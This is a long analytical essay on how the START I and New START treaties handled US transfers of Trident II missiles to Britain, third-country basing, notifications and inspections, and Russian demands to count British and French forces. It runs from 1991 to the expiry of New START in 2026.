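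START I took effect in early December 1994, so the deadline for leaving Holy Loch was early May 1995, though the Navy could leave earlier. The U.S. promise not to repeat the arrangement was a bigger concession than the withdrawal, because it would still apply if the Navy's plans changed. Moscow gave up less with its own promise, since it had no such base to close.

The commentary classifies both promises as political commitments and says the ministers' letters contain no other new ones. On the American interpretation, paragraph 28 had never prohibited operations like those at Holy Loch, so Baker's letter was the only commitment not to resume them. If Washington had sent missile submarines and a tender back to Scotland in 2000, Moscow would have called it a breach of the treaty, and Washington could have replied that it had broken a political promise but no legal obligation.

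Baker and Bessmertnykh could leave this disagreement unresolved because neither government planned such an arrangement. Both wrote that all questions about basing in third countries had been resolved to their "mutual satisfaction".

### Inspections in third countries

The Soviet Union had also wanted a right to inspect American forces abroad. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1990) records how Burt explained the issue to the allies on 7 March. The French ambassador asked whether Soviet inspectors could visit American bomber bases outside the United States. Burt replied that there were no strategic bomber bases abroad, so the question did not arise. He added that the Soviet Union wanted to inspect Holy Loch and that Washington opposed this.

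In his letter of July 1991, Baker still refused to include any treaty provision for inspections outside national territory. Instead, the Eighth Agreed Statement requires the parties to discuss any ambiguity about basing and, if necessary, to exchange information to resolve it. They could do this through diplomats or in the treaty's compliance commission. The statement also leaves open whether the commission might sometimes use inspections or visits to clear up a concern. According to the American commentary, these could take place in third countries, but the treaty gives no right to them.

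If Soviet satellites had photographed what looked like American missile containers at a British port, the Soviet Union could have demanded an explanation. The United States would have had to discuss the matter and provide any information needed to resolve it. The Soviet Union could then have asked for a visit, but the United States could have refused without breaking the treaty. Even if it had agreed, the inspectors would have needed permission from Britain, which was not a party to the treaty.

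Allied consent was a condition that could be met. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including American missiles in Western Europe. Five allies agreed to allow inspections in a separate agreement with the United States, signed in Brussels on 11 December 1987, and were to exchange notes with the Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. The title of Cambridge University Press's online copy of the agreement lists all five allies along with the United States, *Belgium-Federal Republic of Germany-Italy-Netherlands-United Kingdom-United States* (2017).

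The United States was also willing to let Soviet inspectors visit radars in allied countries. At the March 1990 briefing, the Danish ambassador asked when the inspectors would want to visit Thule, an American early-warning radar site in Greenland. Burt did not know, but said the United States had agreed to radar inspections after consulting closely with the British and Danish governments. In return, the Soviet Union was to open two of its own radars.

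So the United States did not object to all Soviet inspections on allied soil. It may have objected under START because it denied basing any strategic arms abroad, whereas both governments accepted that the INF missiles and the radars were there. Accepting inspectors at Holy Loch would have undermined that denial and brought START inspections into Britain while the United States was insisting that the treaty had nothing to do with British forces. These reasons are inferences, since Baker gave none in his letter.

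The decision to leave Holy Loch made the refusal easier for Moscow to accept. The main site it had wanted to inspect would no longer have missile submarines, and Moscow could watch for their return by satellite. But if it suspected a hidden violation in an allied country, Moscow was still worse off than under the INF Treaty.

### Why the basing ban had no exception for allies

The Soviet Union treated basing and transfers as connected problems. In April 1990 Nazarkin told Burt that third-country basing was a "related subject" to non-circumvention, and he linked the two again in October. The same negotiators therefore dealt with both, and they gave Britain an exception to the transfer ban but not to the basing ban.

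The United States needed an exception to the transfer ban to protect its contract to sell Trident II missiles to Britain, but it had no similar contract that the basing ban would affect. It said it had no strategic arms based abroad, and an exception to the basing ban would have protected its use of Holy Loch, in Scotland, which the Navy no longer needed and was about to give up.

The two bans also affected allies differently. A limit on American missile sales would in practice have limited what Britain could own, whereas the basing ban applied to American weapons under American control, so Washington could accept it without making a promise on Britain's behalf. Still, an ally that wanted American heavy bombers based permanently on its territory could no longer have them, however worried it was about its security.

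The United States could get the some freedom it needed to operate abroad from the rules on port visits and temporary bomber deployments. These rules applied to both parties and to any country willing to host, so Washington did not have to name Britain or describe its relationship with it. They were also easier to apply than the transfer exception, because two governments can count 30 bombers or 30 days even if they disagree about what "temporary" means, but they cannot measure a "pattern of cooperation" in the same way.

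The exception covered only the transfer ban and Article XVI, not the basing ban, so it mattered who owned a missile. Britain could keep a Trident missile at a Scottish base if the United States had transferred it under the exception, because the missile was then part of Britain's force and outside the treaty's limits. If the United States had instead offered to station its own missiles there under American command, the basing ban would have applied despite the long history of cooperation with Britain.

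## 1991–2009: supplying Trident under START I

START I's rules depended on whether a missile was American or British, but both countries' navies used identical Trident II missiles. They drew them from a shared stock at Kings Bay, Georgia, and returned them there for servicing. To apply the exception for Britain, the two sides needed a way to record when a missile passed from one country to the other.

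### One stock for two navies

Britain "buys title to an agreed number of a shared stock" of Trident missiles, the defence minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer of February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Missiles*, 2026). It therefore owns a number of missiles rather than particular ones. Britain also pays a yearly contribution to the stock's upkeep, based on its share of the missiles, according to an earlier parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Guided Weapons*, 2019). Both answers date from after START I expired, but Pollard traced the arrangement to the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 and its extension to Trident.

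SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, says instead that Britain leases its missiles from a pool of 58 shared with the US Navy and does not own them. The figure of 58 is a reason to doubt this account, because Britain had itself bought that many missiles by 1998. The whole pool must be larger, since three American Ohio-class submarines with 24 tubes each would need 72. The ministry's account also fits the 1963 agreement, which is a contract of sale. Still, "lease" describes one feature of the arrangement fairly well, since Britain gives missiles back and receives different ones.

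If the United States had only leased the missiles, Russia could have argued that they were still American and that keeping them in Scotland broke START I's basing ban.

Article III of START I, in the U.S. Department of State text, made a new SLBM subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. The missile then joined the stock at Kings Bay as an undeployed American missile, whichever navy would eventually use it. British submarines collected their missiles from Kings Bay and their warheads from the depot at Coulport in Scotland.

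Some years later, Britain returned its Trident missiles to Kings Bay for reprocessing. It had serviced its Polaris missiles at Coulport but decided not to build equivalent facilities for Trident. According to its 1996 defence estimates, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Defence Equipment Programme*, returning the missiles at intervals was more economical.

This saving made Britain more dependent on the exception. START I banned transfers to third States but not from them, so Britain could have returned its missiles for servicing, but receiving serviced ones in exchange was a new transfer to a third State. Without the exception, Britain would have lost the use of its missiles as each submarine's load came due for servicing, even if it had paid for all of them before 1991. The United States could have argued that returning British property was not a transfer, but that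 argument is weak because Britain received different missiles from the ones it handed in.

### What the United States had to report

Under paragraph 8 of Section I of the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*, a START I party that completed a transfer "to or from a third State" under an existing pattern of cooperation had to report it within 48 hours. The report had to give the number and type of items, the date and the place. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, "items" meant those listed in the treaty's database, and the rule applied only to cooperation between the United States and Britain.

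| Event | Status of the missile | American report to the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from the factory to Kings Bay | American, not deployed | Transit, within 48 hours of arrival |
| Passes to a British submarine | Outside the treaty's limits | Transfer to a third State, within 48 hours |
| Is fired by the British submarine in a test | Outside the treaty's limits | No transfer to report |
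| Comes back to Kings Bay for servicing | American, not deployed | Transfer from a third State, within 48 hours |

The protocol does not define "transfer", so it does not specify explicitly when a missile left the American inventory. The sensible reading is that a missile left when the British submarine took it and rejoined on return. Washington could in theory have counted from the day Britain paid, but a payment did not identify any particular missile, and the report had to give a place of transfer, which suits a physical handover much better. This reading also fits paragraph 8's place in the section of the protocol on changes to the database.

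A transfer did not change how many missiles the United States could deploy, because spare missiles did not count towards the American ceilings. The report of a transfer was meant to inform the other parties. According to the American commentary, the treaty's notifications were meant to help each side understand what its satellites detected. A Russian analyst who saw a British submarine at Kings Bay would soon learn from the report how many missiles it had taken away.

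The analyst could also estimate how many missiles Britain held by adding the transfers to Britain and subtracting the returns. That estimate would gradually become too high, because missiles fired in tests were never returned and paragraph 8 did not require a report of their loss. A minister told the House of Lords that HMS Vigilant, the third British Trident submarine, had fired two missiles in October 1997 (Hansard, 1997). Russia would have had to correct its figures using its own observations or British announcements like this one.

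The report did not have to identify individual missiles, although the protocol required identification data when the same party moved an ICBM built for mobile launchers. Russia could therefore know that sixteen missiles had gone out and sixteen had come back, but not whether they were the same ones. The report also did not have to include the submarine's name or the number of warheads each missile would carry. It came after the transfer, so the other parties had no chance to object beforehand.

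START I also let a party suspend its notifications in a crisis, while its forces were dispersed to help them survive an attack. A transfer to Britain during the dispersal could have gone unreported until notifications resumed, when the United States would have had to supply updated totals for the whole database.

The reporting obligation in paragraph 8 covered only hardware listed in the database. The 1996 defence estimates mention that Britain based its submarines' 16-tube missile compartment on the design of the 24-tube American one. Sharing that design helped Britain to build 64 launchers, but the United States did not have to report it because a design was not an item in the database. The United States also did not need the exception for allies to supply the design.

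Outsiders could learn little from the notifications. The parties agreed in May 1994 on what they could publish, and the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) contains the rules. A party could never publish the original text of another's notification, but it could release information about most changes in the database after three months. The sender could keep information about transfers to third States and the movements of mobile missiles secret indefinitely. The United States could therefore stop Russia from publishing the record of British missile movements. Most of what the public knows about the numbers comes from answers to British members of Parliament.

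### Fifty-eight missiles

Britain had procured 44 Trident II missiles by April 1995, according to Hansard (1995). In July 1996 the defence ministry planned to buy 21 more, in three batches of seven in the American fiscal years 1997, 1998 and 1999, which would have brought the total to 65 (Hansard, 1996). The US Department of Defense placed the contract for the first batch on Britain's behalf in November 1996, according to a later answer in Hansard. In October 1997 the new Labour government approved the second batch, bringing the total to 58.

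Britain never received the third batch of missiles. In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the government concluded that 58 missiles were enough, citing improved strategic circumstances, in the text published as Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Strategic Defence Review* (1998). Sixty-five missiles would have filled all 64 British tubes with one to spare. Fifty-eight left six tubes empty, but this mattered less because the fourth submarine was normally out of service for overhaul. SIPRI later put the British holding at 48 missiles, enough for the three submarines in operation.

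Cancelling seven missiles was complicated because American production had been planned around the order. The two governments agreed that Britain would still buy the planned components, keep some as spares and sell the rest back to the United States for its own missiles. According to Hansard (1998), Britain expected to write off about £40 million of surplus spending and save about £50 million. Hansard (1999) reports that by January 1999 Britain had authorised $100.6 million for one year's components, some of them for earlier missile orders.

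These are purchase dates, but the submarines' dates give a rough guide to when the missiles were handed over. HMS Vanguard entered service in December 1994 and HMS Victorious a year later. HMS Vigilant had received missiles by the time of its tests in October 1997, and HMS Vengeance was not due to be launched until late 1998. The submarines therefore received their first missiles over a period of at least four years, and exchanges for servicing continued after that.

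The reporting rule probably did not cover Vanguard's first load of missiles. The submarine entered service in the month START I took effect, and must have collected its missiles earlier. The United States had to give the other parties updated figures for its own missiles within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, but did not have to list transfers already completed.

The purchases also modestly support treating new orders of the same missile as part of the existing pattern. Britain ordered fourteen missiles in 1996 and 1997, years after START I was signed, under a sales agreement that left the number open. If Russia had thought the exception covered only deliveries already promised in 1991, it would have had grounds to protest. It is hard to find any sign that it did, and its long list of complaints in 2010, as newspapers summarised it, was about other matters. The purchases provide no evidence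 on the harder question of whether the exception covered a different type of weapon, because Britain never tried to buy one.

Britain moved away from the air-delivered weapons that had worried Moscow in 1990. The Royal Air Force withdrew its last nuclear bombs in March 1998, leaving Trident as Britain's only nuclear weapon.

### How large the exception was

The missiles Britain held outside START I can be compared with the ceilings inside it. Four submarines with 16 tubes each, and eight warheads on every missile, could carry

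4 × 16 × 8 = 512 warheads.

That is about 8.5 per cent of the 6,000 warheads START I allowed the United States, and 10.4 per cent of the 4,900 it allowed on ballistic missiles.

The calculation assumes that all four submarines are fully loaded at once, which Britain neither planned nor had enough missiles to do after 1998. It also assumes eight warheads per missile. The 1996 defence estimates put the technical maximum at twelve, or 192 per submarine, but the government had promised to deploy no more than 96 on any submarine. In 1998 it reduced that limit to 48, with only one submarine on patrol at a time. It also cut the ceiling on operationally available warheads from 300 to fewer than 200.

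| British force | Warheads | Share of 6,000 | Share of 4,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four full submarines, twelve warheads per missile | 768 | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Four full submarines, eight per missile | 512 | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| All 58 purchased missiles, eight each | 464 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| Ceiling on available warheads before 1998 | 300 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Ceiling from 1998 | Fewer than 200 | Under 3.3% | Under 4.1% |
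| Load of the one submarine on patrol from 1998 | 48 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The rows measure different things. If Britain had joined the treaty with eight warheads attributed to each missile, its total under START I's counting rules would have been 512, even with six tubes empty and 48 warheads at sea. So 512 is the fairest figure to compare with the START limits. The lower rows are better for judging what Britain could have fired at short notice.

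A Soviet planner might have preferred to compare the British force with the American reductions. The United States had to cut 3,310 attributed ballistic missile warheads from its September 1990 level. A British force of 512 warheads equals about 15 per cent of that cut. Even this figure overstates how much the exception offset the cut, because Trident was replacing Britain's existing Polaris submarines. According to the Strategic Defence Review, a Trident submarine on patrol would carry a third less potential explosive power than a Polaris submarine with its final type of warhead, though Trident was far more accurate.

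By any of these measures, the exception was small compared with what START I limited. But its size depended on British policy, and the treaty did not limit it. Britain announced its ceilings voluntarily, Russia had no right to verify them through inspections, and the missiles could carry several times the declared load. The 1998 review, like earlier British statements, did not tie the force to the size of other countries' arsenals.

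SIPRI records that Britain later planned to reduce its whole stockpile, including warheads not deployed, to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021 the government announced that it would instead raise the ceiling to 260, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. That would equal 4.3 per cent of START I's overall limit, but START I had expired by then, and the same British force was a much larger share of New START's lower limit.

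### Russia's complaint about British test launches

On 7 August 2010, eight months after START I expired, Russia's foreign ministry published a 13-page list of alleged American violations of arms control agreements. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reported that the ministry accused the United States of refusing to provide telemetry from Trident II launches on the grounds that the missiles belonged to Britain.

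Telemetry is the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. START I required the parties to exchange recordings of it, along with some of the information needed to interpret them. The other side could use the missile's acceleration and the times at which it released its re-entry vehicles to check how much the missile could lift and how many warheads it had been tested with. If the United States could label its own launches as British, it could have withheld this data from Russia.

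Russia's suspicion had some practical basis. American crews maintained the stock that supplied Britain's missiles, and Britain used American tracking equipment for its tests, so the United States may well have held the recordings Russia wanted. A Trident II launched from a submarine in the Atlantic would also look much the same from a distance whether the American or the British navy fired it.

The American position was legally strong, though, because the treaty's obligations applied to each party's own missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the Soviet negotiator had also accepted an American assurance in July 1990 that the treaty did not cover British submarine launches or American tracking support for them. Russia would have had a better argument about the facts. If it thought a particular launch had come from an American submarine, or that Britain had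 fired more missiles than it had received, it could have compared the launches with the transfer reports under paragraph 8.

The ministry does not seem to have argued the case that way. The Hudson Institute's *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*, a scathing commentary based on the official English version of the list, objects that Britain was not a party to START and that the Russians did not identify the provision the tests had broken. The second criticism is more damaging. Britain had no duty to hand over data because it was not a party, but that does not by itself settle what obligations the United States had to Russia regarding a missile from a common stock.

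The timing suggests that Russia published the list at least partly in retaliation. Ten days earlier, the US State Department had released a report on other countries' compliance, which raised continuing concerns about Russia's conduct under START I. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, the American report covered issues that had been public for years and found the United States in full compliance with its commitments. The week Russia published its list, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee postponed its vote on New START until mid-September (China Daily, 2010). The Russian ministry said that the United States had failed to resolve Russia's concerns about START I while the treaty was in force.

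The two governments had handled similar questions more quietly while the treaty was in force. A leaked American cable, published as WikiLeaks' *JCIC-XXXII* (2008), describes a meeting on telemetry held under the treaty's compliance commission in Geneva on 22 July 2008. The Russian delegation said that two issues concerning Trident II telemetry had been resolved. This shows that Russia could raise Trident tests in the commission and sometimes get an answer that satisfied it. It does not establish that Russia accepted the American position on British tests, because the two issues may have concerned American launches.

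By August 2010 START I had expired, and Russia could no longer seek a correction under it. The two governments still disagreed publicly about whether the United States had complied. Russia had never invoked its 1991 warning that changes in the British arrangement might lead it to withdraw, and it had signed New START in April.

In the same list, the Russian ministry also accused the United States of helping Israel build the three-stage Shavit rocket. It presented this as a violation of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that supplier countries have adopted. The ministry was looking for American violations to publicise, and its list already covered START I, so its use of different rules for this charge fits the reading that START I did not restrict technical help to allies.

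## 2009–2026: New START's version and its expiry

START I expired on 5 December 2009, along with its transfer ban and the exception for Britain. The United States and Russia were already negotiating a replacement in Geneva. They signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Its Article XIII combines the conflicting-obligations clause, the transfer ban and the exception for existing cooperation, which START I had divided between an article and an annex. Russia accepted the British exception almost without dispute, but the negotiators argued about whether the ban should also cover transfers to NATO.

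### The meeting of 29 October 2009

By 2009 Washington, which had refused a transfer ban drafted by Moscow in the 1970s, was proposing one itself, and Moscow did not see why the treaty needed it. A secret cable that later leaked, U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), describes the two delegations going through the American draft on 29 October.

The Russian negotiator, Koshelev, pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already prohibited both countries from transferring nuclear weapons. He was willing to repeat the promise but thought it redundant. He also said the ban had not been in START. The American ambassador, Ries, replied that the ban came directly from the First Agreed Statement. Koshelev may have been thinking of Article XVI, which does not contain the ban.

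Ries correctly argued that the ban went further than the NPT. Article I of the NPT prohibits the nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". A missile without a warhead is not a nuclear weapon, so the NPT allows the United States to sell Trident missiles to Britain. Koshelev said he had heard this distinction from Ukrainian colleagues, who insisted on their right to possess strategic arms without nuclear warheads.

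Ries also argued that the ban was still relevant because it still had an important exception. This is a weak argument on its own, since without a ban the United States would not have needed an exception. But the United States could gain from keeping both the ban and the exception, because Russia would again accept the sales to Britain in a binding text and again promise not to supply strategic missiles to anyone.

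Koshelev said the ban could go into the treaty if the United States wanted it. In return, he asked the Americans to replace "third States" with "third Parties" in the ban, so that it would cover international organisations. He gave the United Nations as an example and added that the wider term would make clear Russia's intention never to transfer strategic arms to Osama bin Laden. Ries called these examples somewhat far-fetched.

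Kuznetsov, a retired admiral on the Russian side, said more directly that international organisations had their own armed forces and asked whether the United States intended to transfer nuclear weapons to NATO.

The idea had a precedent in the 1960s, when NATO discussed a Multilateral Force with its own nuclear weapons. In 1964 Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have committed British bombers and Polaris submarines to the alliance alongside an equal American contribution, according to Zubenko's *Beyond the Bilateral* (2025), a report from the PIR Center in Moscow. Neither force came into being. By 2009 the NPT's ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" already covered warheads given to NATO, so the Russian wording would have mattered only for missiles and bombers.

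The Americans replied that they were not in the practice of transferring strategic arms to international organisations, and that they had written "States" because of their cooperation with Britain. One of them, Dean, noticed that the Russian proposal would ban transfers to any third party but would still exempt only cooperation with a third State. Koshelev conceded that existing cooperation would not be affected, and Kuznetsov said Russia had no objection to the American pattern of cooperation with Britain. The United States promised to study the proposal.

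### What Article XIII says

New START uses the wording Russia wanted. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American commentary for the Senate, the parties undertake not to transfer strategic offensive arms subject to the treaty "to third parties". The exception still covers only patterns of cooperation between a party and "a third State", so the treaty contains the mismatch Dean had noticed.

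| | Who may not receive the arms | Whose existing cooperation is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | Third States | A third State |
| American draft, October 2009 | Third States | A third State |
| Russian proposal, October 2009 | Third Parties | A third State |
| New START, Article XIII (2010) | Third parties | A third State |

The change had little effect on the United States. It could not claim an exception for giving missiles to NATO as an organisation, but it had no plan to do so. Sales to Britain remained legal even though Britain assigns its Trident force to NATO, because the United States transfers the missiles to Britain, which keeps ownership of them. Like START I, Article XIII did not ban technical help.

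The two governments did not settle what the British pattern included. According to the American commentary, Russia acknowledged the pattern and understood it "as it was described during the START Treaty negotiations". But in July 1991 the United States had described it as long-standing help in maintaining the British deterrent, and the Soviet Union as the supply of Trident II. The commentary repeats only the American description and concludes, as the United States did in 1991, that the pattern is not tied to any specific weapon or category of weapons.

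The three unilateral statements accompanying New START dealt with missile defence and the old Trident I missile. None concerned Britain, so Russia did not repeat the Soviet warning that it might withdraw if the British arrangement changed. Russia could still have withdrawn over such a change under the supreme interests clause, with three months' notice instead of the six required by START I.

New START's reporting rules gave Russia a modest new argument for reading the exception narrowly. START I required the United States to report transfers of any "items" in the treaty's database, while New START's equivalent rule mentions only SLBMs. Russia could have argued that the parties would have written a rule for bombers too if they had thought the exception covered bombers. The United States could have answered that a separate rule required each side to report any event that changed its database,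 which would include the loss of a bomber.

Russia also applied the phrase "pattern of cooperation" to its lease of a range at Leninsk in Kazakhstan, where it tests ICBMs. Kazakhstan had been a party to START I but was a third State under New START, which had only two parties. In October 2009 Koshelev said Russia had no patterns of cooperation to declare, but the Russian delegation described the lease as one in its closing statement.

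Russia probably did not need the exception, since it kept ownership and control of the missiles it sent to Leninsk. The negotiators wrote a separate rule for the range there, under which Russia reported each movement within five days and the missile remained listed at the base it had left. START I had treated spare missiles on American submarine tenders in much the same way.

New START kept the basing ban and still let submarines visit foreign ports and bombers deploy abroad temporarily. It required notice of any bomber visit abroad longer than 24 hours, while START I had usually required notice only for visits longer than 30 days.

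### A new date for "existing" cooperation

Like START I, New START exempts cooperation "existing at the time of signature". START I was signed on 31 July 1991 and New START on 8 April 2010, so cooperation that began between those dates could qualify under the new treaty.

The main example was the common missile compartment, the section of a submarine that holds the launch tubes. By 2010 American and British engineers were designing one for the submarines that would replace the Ohio and Vanguard classes. Russia could have called this a new project under START I, but it was already under way when New START was signed.

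The compartment itself probably did not need the exception. An SLBM launcher became subject to New START only when the submarine containing it was first launched, so an American-made tube that went into a British submarine was never an American launcher under the treaty. The ban did not cover designs either. The project mattered more as evidence of the two countries' pattern of cooperation. They are designing submarines to serve for decades and evidently expect to go on sharing missiles, which makes it harder to argue that their existing cooperation ended with the Trident II missiles Britain had already bought.

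The later date also left a gap from 5 December 2009 to 8 April 2010, when neither START I nor New START banned transfers. If the United States had signed a contract to sell missiles to another ally in those four months, New START would have exempted the contract because it already existed when the treaty was signed. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the United States told Russia that its only pattern of cooperation was with Britain. But any treaty that defines "existing" by its own signature date gives both sides a reason to start cooperation before they sign.

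### The dispute over serial numbers

On 4 February 2011, the day before New START took effect, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the United States had secretly agreed to give Russia sensitive information about Britain's nuclear deterrent. According to *WikiLeaks cables* (Moore, Rayner and Hope 2011), American diplomats asked London in 2009 for permission to give Moscow detailed data on the performance of British missiles. Britain refused, but the United States agreed to give Russia the serial numbers of the Trident missiles it transferred to Britain.

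P.J. Crowley, the State Department's spokesman, called the story "bunk" in an email to TIME (*Did Obama Sellout Britain To Russia On Sub Nukes?*). He wrote that the United States had agreed in 1991 to notify Russia of missile transfers to Britain, and had "simply carried forward and updated" the procedure. He added that there was no secret agreement and no compromise of Britain's independent deterrent.

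Crowley was right that the reports were not new and the agreement was not secret. The requirement is in New START's protocol, and President Obama had sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, according to a timeline from BASIC, a British-American research group on nuclear policy. But the word "updated" refers to a real change, because New START added each missile's unique identifier to the report.

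The identifier let Russia follow individual missiles. The United States also had to give Russia the identifier of every new Trident at least 48 hours before the missile left the factory, so Russia could record that a particular missile had left the factory, gone to Britain and come back for servicing. An analyst could also see which missiles had been gone unusually long and check them against known test launches, which START I's totals had not allowed.

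Malcolm Chalmers, a British defence analyst, told the *Telegraph* that the identifiers would give Russia another data point for judging the size of the British arsenal. That seems a fair description. Britain had already announced how many missiles it had bought. It was more careful about warhead numbers, and an American missile's serial number contains no information about the warheads, which Britain fits itself in Scotland. The treaty also prohibited Russia from publishing the identifiers without American agreement.

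The Daily Signal's *Obama and Medvedev sign new START*, a critical post from a conservative American outlet, asked whether the reports breached the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Its Article VII prohibits each country from passing on classified information that the other has made available. The objection is weak because Britain did not make the reported information available. The United States assigns the serial numbers to missiles it has had built, and Britain collects the missiles at an American base. The post also mistakes the 1958 agreement for the legal basis of the missile sales, which is the Polaris Sales Agreement.

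The claim about performance data was potentially more serious, and Crowley's reply, as TIME quotes it, does not address it. If the *Telegraph* was right, Washington asked Britain for permission to give Russia the data, Britain refused, and Russia did not get it. The request may have concerned the telemetry from British test launches that Russia complained about in 2010.

### The same force against a lower limit

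New START allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Britain's 2021 ceiling of 260 warheads, which equals 4.3 per cent of START I's limit, is a much larger share of this one:

260 ÷ 1,550 = 16.8 per cent

This figure overstates the British force because Britain's ceiling covers its whole stockpile, including warheads in storage, while New START counted only the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles, plus one warhead for each deployed bomber. BASIC records that in May 2010 the foreign secretary, William Hague, announced a stockpile of no more than 225 warheads, with up to 160 operationally available. The 160 available warheads, which are closer to what New START counted, equal 10.3 per cent of the treaty's limit. Britain stopped publishing a figure for available warheads in 2021.

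The three-quarters figure also overstates the fall in the limit, since a force counted as 6,000 warheads under START could actually contain fewer. Even with these corrections, Britain's share at least doubled from the 5 per cent that its available warheads represented in the mid-1990s.

Russia usually demands that a treaty count French forces as well. Zubenko puts the French arsenal at about 290 warheads. Adding the British ceiling brings the total to about 550.

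| Warhead limit for each side | Britain (260) as a share | Britain and France (550) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| START I: 6,000 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| New START: 1,550 | 16.8% | 35.5% |
| One-third below New START: 1,033 | 25.2% | 53.2% |

The last row corresponds to President Obama's June 2013 proposal that the two countries cut their deployed strategic weapons by up to a third below the New START limits.

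The Russian demand rests on simple arithmetic. If the United States and Russia each have L warheads and America's allies have A, Russia faces L + A warheads with L of its own, a ratio of 1 + A/L. Halving L doubles A/L, the allies' part of the ratio, even if they build no more warheads. With the figures in the table, the ratio would have been about 1.1 to 1 under START I, 1.35 to 1 under New START and 1.5 to 1 under Obama's proposal.

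How much the ratio matters depends on what Russia fears. If it only needs to be able to destroy its enemies' cities in retaliation, a thousand warheads are plenty, and 550 more on the other side make little difference. If it fears an attack on its own missiles, the ratio matters more, because a smaller force gives the attackers fewer targets while the allies have as many warheads as before. So the Russian argument gets stronger as the limits fall, though the table overstates how strong it was at New START's level.

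France's part in this demand has little to do with the transfer ban. France builds its own missiles, so restrictions on American sales would not have kept its force small. Even a perfect ban on transfers would have left Russia with the same complaint about more than half of the 550 warheads.

### Who wants to count the allies

Russia did not ask for British and French forces to be counted in New START. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told Zubenko that there was too little time. Russian officials linked their scepticism about Obama's 2013 proposal to the absence of other nuclear powers, including Britain and France. After both sides reached New START's ceilings in 2018, Russia began calling regularly for multilateral talks, and it returned to the argument when it suspended the treaty in 2023. That December, Mikhail Ulyanov, its ambassador to international organisations in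 Vienna, said that Britain and France had to be part of talks on a replacement because they coordinated closely with the United States in NATO.

Moscow may already have allowed for these forces. Nazarkin, the Soviet negotiator, told Zubenko that the Soviet military always took them into account when calculating what overall ceilings to accept with the United States. A Russian general said the same when parliament debated START I. These accounts weaken the claim that earlier treaties ignored a threat to Russia, but an allowance that was acceptable at 6,000 warheads might not be acceptable at 1,000.

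According to Zubenko, neither Britain nor France seems to have given an official public answer to the Russian demand. Their officials have said more in private. A British diplomat told Zubenko in May 2025 that Britain accepts it will eventually have to join multilateral talks, and that the best forum would be the group of five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. The diplomat also said that Britain, France and the United States would all refuse to be counted under the same ceiling.

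A shared ceiling would be bad for the United States, Britain and France. If New START's limit of 1,550 warheads had applied to the three together, and Britain and France had used 550, the United States would have had to come down to 1,000 while Russia kept 1,550. The United States would then have had an interest in keeping its allies' forces small, and Britain and France would have had to negotiate the size of their deterrents with it. Separate ceilings would avoid this. The British diplomat mentioned overall warhead ceilings as a possibility, though Britain would first want an agreement on conventional forces in Europe.

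President Macron said in 2020 that Europeans should take part in and sign any treaty to replace the one on intermediate-range missiles. He was offering to discuss weapons that threaten Europe, but not French strategic forces.

The United States has mostly held that arms control with Russia is bilateral, except that it wants to include China. Russia argues that if the United States can ask for limits on China because it has to deter two countries at once, Russia can ask for limits on Britain and France for the same reason. Zubenko adds that Britain and France are America's treaty allies, while China and Russia have no mutual defence commitment.

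### The expiry and what still binds the two states

New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to the reference page *New START*. Its ten-year term began in 2011 and could be extended by at most five years, so the treaty had run for as long as its text permitted. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, nevertheless blamed Washington for the lack of an extension, according to the Russian state media report *New START Treaty Not Extended* (Sputnik, 2026). To keep the limits, the two governments would have needed a new agreement or parallel political promises like those that kept SALT II's limits in place in the 1980s.

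Article XIII ended with the rest of the treaty. No arms control treaty between the United States and Russia now prohibits either from selling strategic missiles or bombers to an ally, or from basing its own strategic arms abroad. The NPT still prohibits both from transferring nuclear warheads, and from helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The Missile Technology Control Regime's export guidelines discourage missile sales but are not a treaty.

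The United States could now sell Trident missiles to France, as long as France supplied the warheads. Such a sale would have clearly breached START I and New START. Russia could likewise sell ICBMs without warheads to an ally. Britain no longer needs an exception, because there is no ban. But if a future treaty again exempts cooperation that exists at signature, any cooperation the United States or Russia starts before then will also be exempt.

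Russian officials have complained about British and French forces throughout 2026. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the two countries were behaving destructively and threatening the security of all Europe, according to RT's *Ryabkov* (2026). In September, Gatilov accused them of building up their strategic arsenals without transparency, according to Kolinichenko's *Gatilov* (2026), a report for the state broadcaster Vesti.

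The clearest recent statement of the demand came on 4 December, when the news agency TASS asked Alexei Meshkov, a senior senator and former ambassador to France, whether Russia still wanted British and French arsenals taken into account. He called the demand correct and fair (Aleshin 2026, *Federation Council Points to the Growth of French and British Nuclear Arsenals*). He said that if reductions ever resumed, it would be essential to add up the West's total potential.

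Meshkov also said, wrongly for most of the period, that the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. France has roughly halved its arsenal since the Cold War, and Britain was reducing its stockpile until it raised the ceiling in 2021.

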